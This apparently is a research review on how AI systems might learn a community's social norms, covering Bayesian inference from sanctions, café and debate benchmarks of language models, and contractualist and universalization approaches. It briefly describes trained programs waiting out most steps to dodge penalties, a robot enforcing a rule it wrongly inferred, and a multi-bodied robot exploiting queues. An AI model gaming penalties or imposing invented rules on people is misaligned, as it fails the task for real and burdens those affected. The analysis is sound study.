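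| Possible rules | One, which the experimenters named | 68, including all the real ones | Anything visible in a single image, such as a player's colour |
| What people want | Unknown, but with probabilities that participants supplied | Known exactly | Not needed to predict sanctions |
| Which events are sanctions | Asking someone to return a tray or pick up litter | None needed | Every zap |

A learner that misjudges who belongs to a group can lose most of the benefit of good evidence about the group's norms. Suppose visitors must keep off the lawn but gardeners may cross it. After the scolding, the learner sees three gardeners cross and nobody objects. If it counts them as members of the same group, it multiplies the odds by 0.41 three times, and the thirtyfold increase shrinks to a doubling. The learner could add the hypothesis that the rule applies only to people without overalls, but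 it would first have to recognise overalls as a possible distinction. In its review of earlier work, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) treats detecting sub-communities and detecting norms as separate questions.

A learner can't infer a rule that isn't on its list of possible rules. A list that mentioned only places, times and objects would leave out the custom of waiting for the long-standing resident's nod. A longer list is more likely to include the right rule, but it also gives the learner more ways to mistake accidents for rules. A belief about what norms are for could help the learner choose among the rules on the list, but only if that belief is sound.

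### Recognising a sanction

In the lawn example, the learner inferred the norm almost entirely from the scolding, and already knew that it was a scolding. Vinitsky and colleagues assume that all players know which events are sanctions. Li and colleagues mark every offender in their test with a red X, but there are no such marks in a care home.

Vinitsky and colleagues discuss the example of a car horn. Being honked at is unpleasant mainly because drivers understand honking as a rebuke, which is a fact about their culture. Drivers also honk to warn of danger, and people may disagree about whether a honk was a rebuke or a warning. Vinitsky and colleagues think the context usually makes this clear, but a newcomer may not know how to read it.

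Even in Vinitsky and colleagues' own game, zaps were an ambiguous sign of disapproval, because players also zapped one another to get at the berries. The classifiers soon predicted zaps accurately from single images. But the researchers suspect that the first "norm" the classifiers learned may have been something like zapping anyone who might compete for a berry, which would mean that they were counting competition as disapproval.

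Silence is even harder to interpret. Vinitsky and colleagues count it as approval whenever a player could have zapped someone and didn't. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, describe a child in a restaurant who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor. Nobody reacts, so throwing shells might be either optional or obligatory there. Olson and Forbus propose a method that can assign evidence to a set of possibilities without dividing it between them. For example, the child could put a weight of 0.7 on "obligatory or optional" and leave 0.3 uncommitted, which represents the child's ignorance clearly but doesn't reduce it.

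In other cases, the punishment is silence. If residents usually chat over their tea and stop when a certain visitor sits down, the visitor may have done something wrong. A learner that knew how much they habitually talk could notice the change without knowing their norms. But it would still have to rule out shyness, or sympathy for someone who has just had bad news.

An act alone doesn't always show whether it is a sanction. Laughter can be mocking or friendly, and refusing a gift can be an insult or good manners. In the ultimatum game, an Au player who refuses 60 coins out of 100 may only be avoiding a debt, without disapproving of the proposer. The refusal can look like a penalty for generosity because it also costs the proposer the other 40 coins.

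Norms can also be learned from language, but this may not be easier than inferring them from behaviour. Olson and Forbus built a system that learns norms from English sentences and records separately how common an act is and whether it is permitted, since people often do things they condemn, such as cheating. However, a sentence like "You shouldn't walk on the grass" may be a rule or advice about shoes. Understanding it also requires knowing the community's language, and anyone who knows the language has already learned a lot from the community.

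### Estimating rules and sanctions together

A learner that doesn't know which responses are sanctions could start with a guess, use it to infer the rules, use the rules to improve the guess, and repeat. Whether this is circular depends on what each round adds.

Suppose people laugh at visitors who cross the lawn. Either crossing is forbidden and the laughter is mocking, or crossing is allowed and the laughter is friendly. Both explanations predict the laughter equally well, so a learner that starts with odds of 3 to 2 in favour of the first should keep those odds after observing it. But suppose the learner reasons in a circle. It treats its belief that the laughter is mocking as new evidence that crossing is forbidden, then treats its belief that crossing is forbidden as new evidence that the laughter is mocking, and multiplies the odds by 1.5 each time. After ten steps, the odds are about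 86 to 1, although the learner has seen nothing new.

New observations can break it if the two pairs predict different things. Suppose that people who have been mocked stay off the lawn next time with probability 0.8, and people who have met with friendly laughter do so with probability 0.3. If three of the visitors come back and all walk round the lawn, the odds that the laughter was mockery rise from 3:2 to about 28:1. The learner could also use other anchors, such as whether the people who laughed later left those visitors out of a card game, or whether they laugh in the same way when someone drops a plate.

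This calculation assumes that people avoid what hurts them. Without that assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair is possible again. The visitors might enjoy mockery, hate friendliness, and always act against their own wishes, and no observation can exclude this. But the assumption is about people in general, so the learner doesn't have to take it from the community. The learner can therefore recognise a sanction without already knowing the local norms, provided that the sanction has consequences the learner can observe and that people everywhere dislike.

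Even this would leave some ambiguities. A nurse who shouts at anyone crossing the lawn may be afraid they will slip on the wet grass, and her warning keeps people off just as well as a rebuke would. A learner that only wanted to avoid being shouted at could ignore the difference until a dry day, when a warning would no longer apply but a prohibition might. To tell the two apart, the learner could check whether she also shouts in dry weather, or whether she is colder afterwards to people who ignored her.

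A learner that helps enforce norms can change the norms it is trying to learn. Suppose a care robot wrongly decides that crossing the lawn is forbidden and starts beeping at people who do it. They stop crossing, new residents copy them, and before long people disapprove of anyone who crosses. The robot's belief is now true, but only because of the beeping. To find out what the norm was without its interference, the robot would need records from before it first beeped.

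## What AI systems learn when placed in an unfamiliar community

A care robot built today would probably run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Unlike agents that start with information only about apples or berries, it would start with a good deal of information about norms, because people often write about how others should behave.

### What models know from text

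*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested this knowledge on 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. Americans had rated how appropriate each one was on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for each scenario, and its estimates were closer to the averages than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. Three later models each did better than at least 96 per cent of participants.

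The comparison favours the models because they had to estimate the average rating, while the participants gave their own. A participant who knows that most people dislike gum-chewing in class but sees nothing wrong with it would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness mainly report what they think the shared standard is. The models also made some large mistakes. GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for reading in church at 2.7, but it was 6.4, perhaps because some participants were thinking of hymn books.

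Models are much less accurate about how norms differ between societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared four models' estimates with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey averages did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For the average scenario, the correlation between their estimates and the survey results was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

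The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest people may write more openly about differences over vulgar behaviour. Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the models recovered the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic. When the question named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. These results don't show whether the models lack the knowledge or the questions failed to bring it out.

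A model that learns from text avoids much of the circularity problem, because people have already written down what they count as an insult or a fair share. But the model is relying on the community's own concepts, so its knowledge still depends on that community. It also can't learn the television customs of one care home from text if nobody wrote them down. To test whether models can learn such customs on the spot, two research teams invented norms that no text describes.

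### Fifty norms in a simulated café

Li and colleagues put models in a café laid out as a grid, where six to ten agents each try to reach a goal, such as the counter or a seat, and then leave. The model controls one agent, the newcomer, and simple planning programs control the rest. The newcomer earns 10 points for each of its two goals. It loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for causing a collision and 20 for breaking the hidden norm, so breaking the norm never increases its total score.

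The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm. At each step it sees a picture of the café, chooses a move and writes down its best guess. One of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe breaches.

In the test that follows, the newcomer has to rely on its final guess. It plays three times in the café and three times in another place, such as a bank or a library, with new starting positions and goals. The shortest route always breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds if it reaches both goals without breaking the norm. The table shows success rates in the café.

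| Kind of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12 norms) | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 100% |
| Procedure (11) | Nobody may move on two turns in a row | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% | 84.8% |
| Coordination (16) | The queue zigzags away from the counter | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% | 91.7% |
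| Allocation (11) | People fill the seats from left to right | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 84.8% |
| All 50 | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 90.7% |

Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7 per cent of its goals in the café, so getting around was not the main difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol usually succeeded once it was told the norm, so most of its failures came from not finding the norm. What the models learned carried over fairly well to other places, where Claude Opus 5 succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time. These results don't cover the newer models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since announced.

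Li and colleagues also give a figure of 88 per cent for people, but it uses only the best performance on each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so each norm had about four attempts. If people succeeded 40 per cent of the time, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed 87 per cent of the time. The figure shows that people can solve most of these problems, but not that a typical person does better than Claude Opus 5.

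The researchers also trained simpler programs by trial and error, with a million steps of practice for each norm, but these learned very little from penalties alone. Without penalties, they reached nearly all their goals in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties, they succeeded in at most 12.7 per cent of the tests. They spent more than half their steps waiting, which avoids penalties even if a program hasn't learned what they are for, and in about a fifth of the tests they did nothing else.

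### Learning from one's own breaches

Li and colleagues tracked the models' progress by having GPT-5.6 Sol grade every guess against the true norm. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and hardly at all after that, although the newcomers kept breaking norms. Guesses improved most after the newcomer itself broke a norm, less after other agents broke one, and barely at all after other agents complied. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

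In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group, identifiable by shirt colour. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without being sanctioned, but the model kept its guess. It gave up the guess only after it was sanctioned for one of its own moves.

Observers in this café punish every breach, so a single one of those 173 moves was enough to refute the guess. The evidence would have been overwhelming even if they had punished only 60 per cent of breaches, as in the lawn example, because ten breaches in a row would then go unpunished only about once in 10,000 times.

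However, the set-up made other agents' sanctions harder to use. The model received a written note when it broke the norm itself, but had to spot a red cross in the picture when another agent did. Its memory covered its last ten steps, including the other agents' positions but not their sanctions, and up to five of its own earlier breaches. In the case above, the last ten steps would have contained about 30 of the contradictory moves, but no record of whether anyone had punished them. The model could have noted this in its guess but didn't. A fairer comparison would give the model the same written record of everyone's sanctions.

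A newcomer that learns a community's norms mainly by breaking them burdens the people around it. For example, it may learn that nobody is allowed to vacuum after lunch only by waking a resident.

Li and colleagues tried to train the skill directly. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, which were variants of the same four kinds. In the most successful version, the model practised choosing permitted moves and judging whether other agents' moves broke the norm. On norms it hadn't trained on, its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53 per cent, barely better than guessing, to 84 per cent.

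In the full café test, its success rate rose only from 0 to 13.7 per cent, or about seven of 51 tests. It still hardly changed its guesses after watching others. Judging a single move with the history of the interaction laid out seems easier than collecting the evidence while trying to reach a seat. A larger model might benefit more from the training.

### A community that refuses to answer

Wynn and colleagues made the sanction less obvious. Their newcomer was a small language model that discussed difficult multiple-choice questions with two other models. Reading the other models' reasoning improved its answers, but they shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's latest message followed a hidden norm. Otherwise they replied "No response." The 48 norms concerned the form of a message, requiring it, for example, to contain a star, have fewer than 30 words, or begin with the made-up word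 "gramblix". Over 50 questions, the newcomer went from mostly watching to mostly taking part.

In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten discussions. It rarely followed the norm, even when it ran on the much stronger Claude Sonnet, and it answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly. Wynn and colleagues then added a second step, in which a model edited the newcomer's message before the others saw it. They compared four ways of doing this:

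- **Direct Edit** rewrites the message to match the way the other agents write, without stating a rule.
- **Infer + Edit** first describes the norm in a sentence or two, then applies the description.
- **Contrastive** compares the other agents' messages with those of the newcomer that met with a refusal.
- **Theory of Mind** estimates what each of the other agents believes the norm to be, and combines the estimates with the newcomer's own guess.

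Direct Edit, which does not involve inferring the norm, did best on average, with messages that followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time. Infer + Edit was less reliable, reaching 63 per cent with the strongest editing model, Gemma 4 31B, but only 12 per cent with GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B.

Copying a style can work well for one norm and fail for another that is almost identical. When Qwen3 8B did the direct editing, 62 per cent of the messages that had to begin with the made-up word "gramblix" did so, compared with less than 2 per cent of those that had to begin with "zorbax", another made-up word. A learner that had understood the first rule should also have been able to follow the second.

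Some of the failures may come mainly from difficulty in following a norm rather than in discovering it. Messages followed norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, about 61 per cent of the time, but norms that required an exact count only 17 per cent of the time. Language models often fail to use a word exactly twice, even when told to.

### Habits mistaken for rules

The models in both tests also learned rules that nobody enforced. In the café, Claude Opus 5 often ended up with four or more rules, although there was only one norm to find. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify these rules, and it judged that 43 per cent had no basis in the norm and another 29 per cent just repeated the instructions. In one case, Claude Opus 5 described the shape of the queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several forbidden areas. A newcomer with rules like these can still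 pass the test, because it may reach its goals while avoiding more of the café than necessary. Such rules would do more harm if a robot enforced them on people.

Wynn and colleagues tested this tendency by giving the other agents personal habits that had no effect on whether they answered. One agent might include a star in every message and another the word "side". The newcomer copied many of these habits, and the editing methods that followed the norm most often also copied the most habits. When the norm was to include a lightning-bolt symbol, a Theory of Mind editor concluded that every message needed the lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

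The newcomer had the evidence it needed to tell norm from habit. If one agent uses stars and the other doesn't, and both get answers, stars can't be compulsory. The newcomer could also have left out the star and seen whether the others still replied. Comparing accepted messages with its own rejected ones, as the Contrastive editor does, is less useful, because the rejected messages may lack both the lightning bolt and the star.

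Copying everything can be sensible, though. If including a star does no harm and silence does a lot, an uncertain newcomer does well to include the star. Preschool children also copy pointless actions, apparently because they think the actions are norms, but Wynn and colleagues cite research showing that they copy fewer when copying has a greater downside.

The researchers therefore set up a test in which copying used up words the models needed for their answers. They limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. The newcomer and its editor both knew the limit. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, the newcomer's accuracy and its rate of following the norm both fell by more than half. A selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the lightning bolt. The lightning bolt may also have been harder to notice in a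 transcript full of sonnets, but that wouldn't explain why the newcomer had no room left to answer the question.

GPT-5.6 Sol was more selective in the café. For eight norms that it had already learned perfectly, Li and colleagues gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as always leaving by the same door. It still succeeded every time on six of the eight, and never mistook the habit for the norm. On one of the other two, it interpreted the agents' regular pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the ban on using the bottom door. Its better result may be due to the red crosses, which identify the offending move, whereas "No response." could refer to anything in a message. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a much stronger model than the editors in the debates.

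### What the researchers supplied

Both tests use arbitrary norms so that models can't rely on what they have read. As with dress codes, someone who knew what norms are for still couldn't work out which door to avoid or whether to write "gramblix". The café's queues are a partial exception, because a newcomer who knows why people queue could expect a line at the counter, but not that it would zigzag. The tests therefore measure how well models infer norms from behaviour and sanctions alone. They don't show whether a theory of what norms are for would help.

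Both tests also avoid the hardest part of the circularity problem, recognising sanctions and group members without already knowing the norms. The instructions in the café state that a social norm may apply, that the task is to infer it, and that a red cross means someone has broken it. Everyone present is subject to the same norm, and where a norm treats groups differently, shirt colours show who belongs to which group. In the debates, both other agents always know the norm and enforce it. Neither test includes someone who scolds people for personal reasons, or visitors who are allowed to ignore the norm.

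In the debates, the instructions to the editors contain further assumptions. Those for Infer + Edit and Contrastive tell the editor that a hidden norm exists and that the penalty for breaking it is unhelpful replies. Those for Theory of Mind add that the norm concerns things like symbols, wording and format, and that differences in length are irrelevant. This helps the editor find a norm about a symbol, such as a lightning bolt, but one of the 48 norms was to write fewer than 30 words, and for that norm the instructions told the editor to ignore the evidence it needed.

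The newcomer with only its memory was closest to the position of a new arrival in a care home. Nobody told it that there was a norm or that "No response." was a sanction. It was told only to find constructive ways to resume the discussion if others avoided it. Although it had transcripts of messages that followed the norm, its own messages hardly ever did. The Direct Edit instructions also contain nothing about a norm or a sanction. The editor only had to make the message consistent with the way the others communicate, and that was enough to produce messages that followed the norm more often than not.

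## Using a norm's function to learn it and to extend it to new cases

Many real rules, such as those about sharing food or taking turns, benefit people, unlike the arbitrary norms in the café and the debates. A learner that expects rules to be useful may need less evidence to find them.

### Usefulness as a starting assumption

A learner that uses Bayes' rule needs a starting probability, or prior, for each rule on its list. Oldenburg and Tan gave all 68 of their candidate rules the same 5 per cent. A learner that assumed norms serve cooperation would start higher for rules that do people more good. Let v stand for what people value, and let W(r, v) be the welfare that a rule r would bring them, judged by those values, compared with having no such rule. The assumption is then:

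The weight of a rule r, given values v, is proportional to e raised to the power of W(r, v).

Each extra unit of welfare multiplies the weight by about 2.7. In the earlier example, a learner had to see agents pass up a neighbour's apples 14 times to become 95 per cent sure of the rule. If the rule adds 2 units of welfare, the starting odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and 10 sightings are enough. If the rule lowers welfare by 1 unit, the learner needs 17 sightings.

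The learner therefore finds useful rules sooner, but takes longer to find silly ones. It would also be slower to believe in burdensome rules that don't exist. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomers, for example, imagined a ban on moving while the river was dirty.

To calculate W, however, the learner has to know what people value. Oldenburg and Tan gave the learner this information, but a newcomer to a real community has to infer it, often from behaviour that the norms have shaped.

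### Revenge and the value of honour

Suppose a learner has watched Sicilian families take revenge and is sure that a norm requires it. The learner starts with two accounts of what Sicilians value and thinks them equally likely. If Sicilians prize honour, the norm raises their welfare by 2 units, and if they care only about life and money, it lowers it by 5. Both accounts fit everything the learner has seen, since a man who cares nothing for honour may still take revenge to keep his customers and allies.

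Weighting each account by the welfare the norm would bring gives e² for honour and e⁻⁵ for life and money, so the odds in favour of honour are e⁷, or about 1,100 to 1. The observations of the Sicilians fit both accounts equally well. The conclusion that they prize honour comes from the learner's assumption that norms serve people. Using their love of honour to explain the norm would therefore be circular, and the learner would have the same trouble as anyone else in defining honour without reference to the norms of revenge.

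The size of the odds depends on the modeller's choices. The figure of 1,100 comes from weighting each pairing of norm and values directly. If the weights under each set of values must add up to 1, and the only alternative to revenge is having no such norm, the odds are about 130 to 1. The odds also depend on the unit of welfare, which the Sicilians' behaviour doesn't determine. In units ten times as large, the gain is 0.2 and the loss 0.5, and direct weighting gives odds of only 2 to 1.

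The assumption is also too strong, because enforcement can sustain harmful rules. Suppose half of all norms persist because they benefit people, and the other half persist only because they are enforced and are as likely to require revenge as not. The odds of 130 to 1 then fall to less than 3 to 1. The learner may also have left out an explanation. If revenge deters thieves, it could be worth 2 units even to people who care only about life and money, and the prior would give no reason to prefer honour as the explanation.

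A learner with this prior would make its worst mistakes about oppressive norms. Faced with a caste system, it would tend to conclude that people at the bottom value their place, since otherwise the rules would hurt them too much. The more a norm appeared to hurt people, the more confident the learner would become that they had some hidden reason to like it.

### Evidence from outside the norm

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, so the learner has to assume something about people. But it can avoid deriving their values from the norm in question by looking for choices that the norm influences less.

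Choices made in private are one source of evidence. Suppose a family that cares only about life and money would accept a secret payment instead of revenge with a probability of 0.8, and a family that prizes honour would do so with a probability of 0.1. Each family that accepts divides the odds in favour of honour by 8, so four families would bring them from 1,100 to 1 down to about 1 to 4. This test fails if a family loses honour only when the neighbours find out, because families of both kinds might then take the money.

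Exemptions are informative for a similar reason. If a respected priest releases a family from the duty of revenge and they are relieved, the norm was probably a burden to them. If they feel insulted, or take revenge anyway, they probably value honour. The learner would also have to check that the neighbours accept the exemption, since a family that still expects the neighbours' contempt for not taking revenge hasn't really been released.

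People who leave the community can show what they do when nobody around them expects revenge. But those who disliked the norm most may have been the first to leave, so their behaviour is a poor guide to the values of the people who stayed.

The learner could also ask people for their reasons. Their answers may follow norms about what one ought to say, so a statement made at some personal sacrifice, like Franca Viola's refusal to marry, is better evidence than a conventional opinion. It is also hard to know what to ask. *Full-Stack Alignment* points out that one could ask a person to make infinitely many comparisons, and that choosing among them requires a theory of value. For example, to find out whether someone values integrity, one might ask about telling the truth when a lie would be kinder, but only someone who already understands integrity would know to ask this. An outsider who doesn't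 know what honour involves may likewise offer Sicilians the wrong choices.

### Three levels of compliance

A learner that has correctly identified a norm still has to decide what the norm requires in a new situation. In 2022, Tan Zhi-Xuan distinguished three levels at which a machine might comply with a norm.

- **Mere compliance** means following the rule as it stands. In the care home, nobody may change the channel until the long-standing resident nods, so while she is in hospital nobody may change it at all.
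- **Wilful compliance** includes the terms that people leave unspoken. The residents may take it for granted that the custom applies only when she is in the room, or that her closest friend nods in her place.
- **Enlightened compliance** means following the principles behind the rule, which may involve revising it. If the custom exists to prevent quarrels and has begun to cause them, the machine might suggest a rota.

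Zhi-Xuan argued that machines can reach the highest level only if they understand what functions norms serve, so that they can adapt those norms to new situations. They would have to reconstruct the social processes that produced the norms. A robot that was unsure what the custom required would ask the residents, and it would need their consent before acting on a new rule.

This safeguard avoids some of the circularity, because the residents can correct a robot that has misjudged what they value. The robot must still judge which cases are doubtful, because asking about everything would be a nuisance. It must also decide whom to ask. If it follows the majority, 60 per cent of the residents could vote to exploit the other 40 per cent.

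### What if everybody did that?

One method a machine could use to judge a new case from a norm's function is universalization, which means asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same thing. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied whether people reason this way. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of research on how people reason about agreements, describes the kind of story they used, in which a man could start fishing in a lake with a new kind of hook. If only a few people use the hook, they all benefit, but if too many do, the fish population collapses.

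In the model that Levine and colleagues tested, an act is acceptable in proportion to how much expected welfare would change if everyone who wanted to do it felt free to. Suppose that 20 people fish in the lake and that a hook brings its user 1 extra unit. If more than 6 people use one, the fish die out and each of the 20 loses 10 units. Letting everyone who wants the hook use it adds 3 units if 3 people want it, but removes 200 if 10 do. The man should therefore leave the hook at home in the second case, even though his own fishing would do no harm.

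Across five studies, adults and children sometimes judged in this way. Their judgements depended on how many people were interested, how many hooks the lake could bear, and how these two numbers combined. Standard models based on an act's outcome, fixed rules or existing norms did not explain the pattern. When Levine and colleagues also measured how good or bad participants thought the outcomes were, the model precisely predicted participants' judgements of these problems.

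Universalization can therefore apply the function of fishing norms to a new hook that no norm mentions. An outsider could do much of the calculation by counting fish and asking who wants the hook. But the method also requires a description of the act that everyone would be free to do. Someone who uses the hook on their birthday is both "using the new hook" and "using the new hook on one's birthday", but only the first would empty the lake if everyone were free to do it.

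Universalization also requires knowing what people value, which is fairly obvious in the fishing case. If everyone felt free to change the channel while the resident was in hospital, the viewers would see more of what they liked, but she might be dishonoured. A robot can't work out from universalization how much the dishonour matters. Neither universalization nor the specification F determines whether to keep left or right in the corridor.

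### Simulating an agreement

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* treats universalization as one of several shortcuts to an ideal agreement, the one everyone affected would reach if they could bargain with full information and unlimited time. Other shortcuts include simulating the bargain and following a rule based on the result of an earlier bargain. A machine would choose the method whose expected benefit most outweighs the resources it requires, such as computing time or the effort of asking people.

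The proposal measures an arrangement's benefit by multiplying together everyone's gains relative to what would happen if people didn't cooperate. Suppose the arrangement affects two viewers on the afternoon when the resident is away, and that they would quarrel and gain nothing without an arrangement.

| What the viewers value | Product of gains from a show of hands | Product of gains from leaving her channel on |
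|---|---|---|
| Seeing programmes they like | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Honouring her | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 × 3 = 12 |

The formula recommends a show of hands if the viewers mainly want to see programmes they like, and her channel if they want to honour her. The robot has to know which of these they want before it can use the formula, so it can't use the formula to find out what the custom is for.

The answer also depends on whose gains are counted. Suppose the viewers only want good programmes, but the absent resident counts as a third party. She gains nothing from a show of hands and 1 from leaving her channel on. The products are now 12 × 0 = 0 and 4 × 1 = 4, so her channel stays on. Multiplying the gains protects people whom a majority might ignore, but it also means that adding one party can change the answer.

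The proposal works better when people have made their wishes clear. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but someone invites all the affected neighbours to a New Year's Eve party and they agree that it may go on late. A police officer who doesn't know this would reasonably stop the party. A machine that knew about the agreement, and understood the ban as a substitute for asking every neighbour each time, would have good grounds for an exception. It wouldn't have to infer the neighbours' values from their obedience to the ban, because they have said what they want.

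To test whether language models can reason like this, the researchers wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In the 120 easy ones, following a familiar rule and simulating a bargain led to the same answer. In the 120 hard ones, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it normally protects. For example, an agent might have to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator nobody can reach.

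Four models worked through the cases under different instructions. When told to apply rules, they used little computing and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. When told to simulate a bargain, they were almost always right but produced the most text. When told to choose between the two methods, they mostly applied rules to easy cases and simulated bargains more often for hard ones, achieving high accuracy with a moderate amount of computing.

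However, the researchers decided the right answers by working out what a bargain would produce. High accuracy therefore shows that models can apply this theory when told to, but not that a real collaborator would forgive them for opening the file. The cases also described the benefits and harms, whereas a care robot would have to discover them.

### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* begins with the question of what to count as a value, which these calculations leave open. It proposes replacing bare preferences with "thick models of value", which represent why people care about something and how their values and norms support one another. A list of preferences can't distinguish someone who puts work before friends out of ambition from someone who does so under pressure. A written principle such as "be helpful" contains more information, but doesn't specify whether a machine should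 help a student by supplying the answers to a take-home exam.

Thick models would restrict what counts as a value or a norm without dictating which ones people should have. A model might require, for example, that a norm be accepted by the community, help people cooperate in practice, or come from a legitimate process. If norms had to help people cooperate, a machine might wrongly ignore a dress code that the community enforced. The dress code would count if acceptance were enough, but the machine would then have to learn from the community what it accepts.

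One method the proposal draws on, developed by Klingefjord and colleagues, might help with honour. They interviewed people about hard choices, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. They asked what people would pay attention to when choosing an answer, rather than which answer they preferred. Participants then judged which of these considerations was wiser in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value was not chosen.

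A robot could ask the care home's viewers a similar question. The custom probably serves to honour the resident if they pay attention to whether she would feel forgotten, and is more likely to serve to avoid quarrels if they pay attention to whether everybody gets a turn. Their answers can help avoid the circularity because they are separate from the viewers' obedience to the custom, although the viewers may have learned these concerns from the custom itself. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes thick models as still mostly theoretical and lists the ability to adapt and justify norms among the open research questions.

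### Reading a community's judgements, whatever their content

Hadfield and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell think a machine should start by learning to read and predict how a community responds to behaviour, whatever that community's norms require. Hadfield thinks a person placed in any human community, at any time in history, could work out what was acceptable there without bringing a list of norms. She wants machines to have the same general ability.

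She gives two reasons why machines can't learn norms from their purpose alone. First, the content of silly rules is arbitrary, so nobody can work it out from a purpose. Second, norms change. During the Covid pandemic, the norms about wearing masks shifted so quickly that a machine trained on last month's judgements could have been wrong, however well it understood the norms' purpose. She therefore wants machines to pay special attention to what people punish, since punishment sustains the rules and shows when they have changed.

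For new cases, where nobody has yet punished anyone, Hadfield also proposes that a machine should predict what the community's institutions will decide. These institutions settle what is acceptable, and they range from courts and councils of elders to a conversation among colleagues about who left the milk out. To predict their decisions, the machine must know how the community argues, including who may speak and which reasons count. Law students, for example, learn to make their arguments consistent with earlier judgements or to explain why they depart from them. On the afternoon when the resident is in hospital, a robot would do well to find out whom the others turn to when they disagree.

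She applies this to a well-known puzzle about a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward depends only on the boxes. A human worker on the same terms would walk round the vase, because he can imagine the employer docking his pay or people thinking him an idiot. He doesn't need to know why people object to breaking vases, as long as he can predict that they will object.

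Leibo and colleagues likewise define a norm by how people respond to behaviour. They call a behaviour normative if people who may be strangers to one another conventionally encourage it or discourage its opposite. The convention continues because people follow precedent, and the definition doesn't require the convention to do any good. Some norms, such as how close to stand to someone, can't be put precisely into words, so nobody could derive them from a statement of their purpose.

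Both accounts still give norms functions, but these belong to a whole system of norms rather than to any one rule. Hadfield thinks shared norms let people specialise, since someone who gathers berries all day must be able to count on getting water from someone else. She also suggests that groups whose norms were both stable and adaptable did better than others. For Leibo and colleagues, standards of appropriate behaviour help people settle conflicts and live together without sharing the same goals.

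*Societal and technological progress* gives a further reason to doubt simulated agreements. It rejects the assumption that rational people would eventually converge, and compares society to a quilt of communities whose values and norms differ permanently. If it is right, there may be no single agreement for a machine to approximate, and the result of a simulated bargain would depend on how someone set it up.

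A machine that predicts judgements still has to take purposes into account. When the viewers discuss what to do with the television, one may say that it is still her television, and another that the custom was only ever meant to stop arguments. To predict who will win, the robot has to identify which purpose the others find convincing. The relevant purpose is the one they give the custom, whether or not it explains why the custom exists.

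### Rules made for humans

Charlie Steiner, another researcher, agreed with Zhi-Xuan about enlightened compliance but thought that everything short of it would be awful. A machine that took norms literally would behave like a bad lawyer and alienate people. He argued that our rules work only because the people who follow them have human habits, morals and limitations. If octopuses adopted our rules, the rules would probably fail, even if the octopuses had watched us to learn each rule's effects.

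Queueing, for example, shares out snacks reasonably well among people who can stand in only one place and get tired of waiting. A robot with twenty bodies could hold a place in every queue in town without getting tired, and sell the places. It would break no rule of queueing, but queueing would no longer share out the snacks well. Someone who had seen only human queues might never have thought to mention that queueing depends on each person having one body.

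Zhi-Xuan replied that the objection may apply strongly only once AI services run most of the economy. Until then, machines would mainly assist people in existing jobs, where existing norms or extensions of them would be enough, and communities would have time to adjust their rules. Zhi-Xuan conceded that such a gradual transition was far from certain and that a sudden one would make Steiner's worries much more serious, but thought that learning everyone's preferences would be even harder.

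The reply depends on how quickly machines take on work of their own, and it doesn't resolve the problem with queues, since even a few such robots could spoil a queue. But the example supports Zhi-Xuan's claim that machines need to understand functions. A robot that understood what queues do for people could foresee the problem, while one that relied on sanctions might learn of it only after people in the queue got angry.

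### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides want machines to learn norms from communities and expect norms to change, but they disagree about whether a particular norm's purpose is a good guide to how the community will judge a new case. This is partly an empirical question, and the answer probably varies from norm to norm. In Bali in the 1970s, a learner that used only the officials' requirements would have concluded that farmers should plant as often as they could. A learner with a model of how synchronised planting controls pests could have predicted that the farmers would want their old schedules back, but it could not have predicted what they would offer at the temples.

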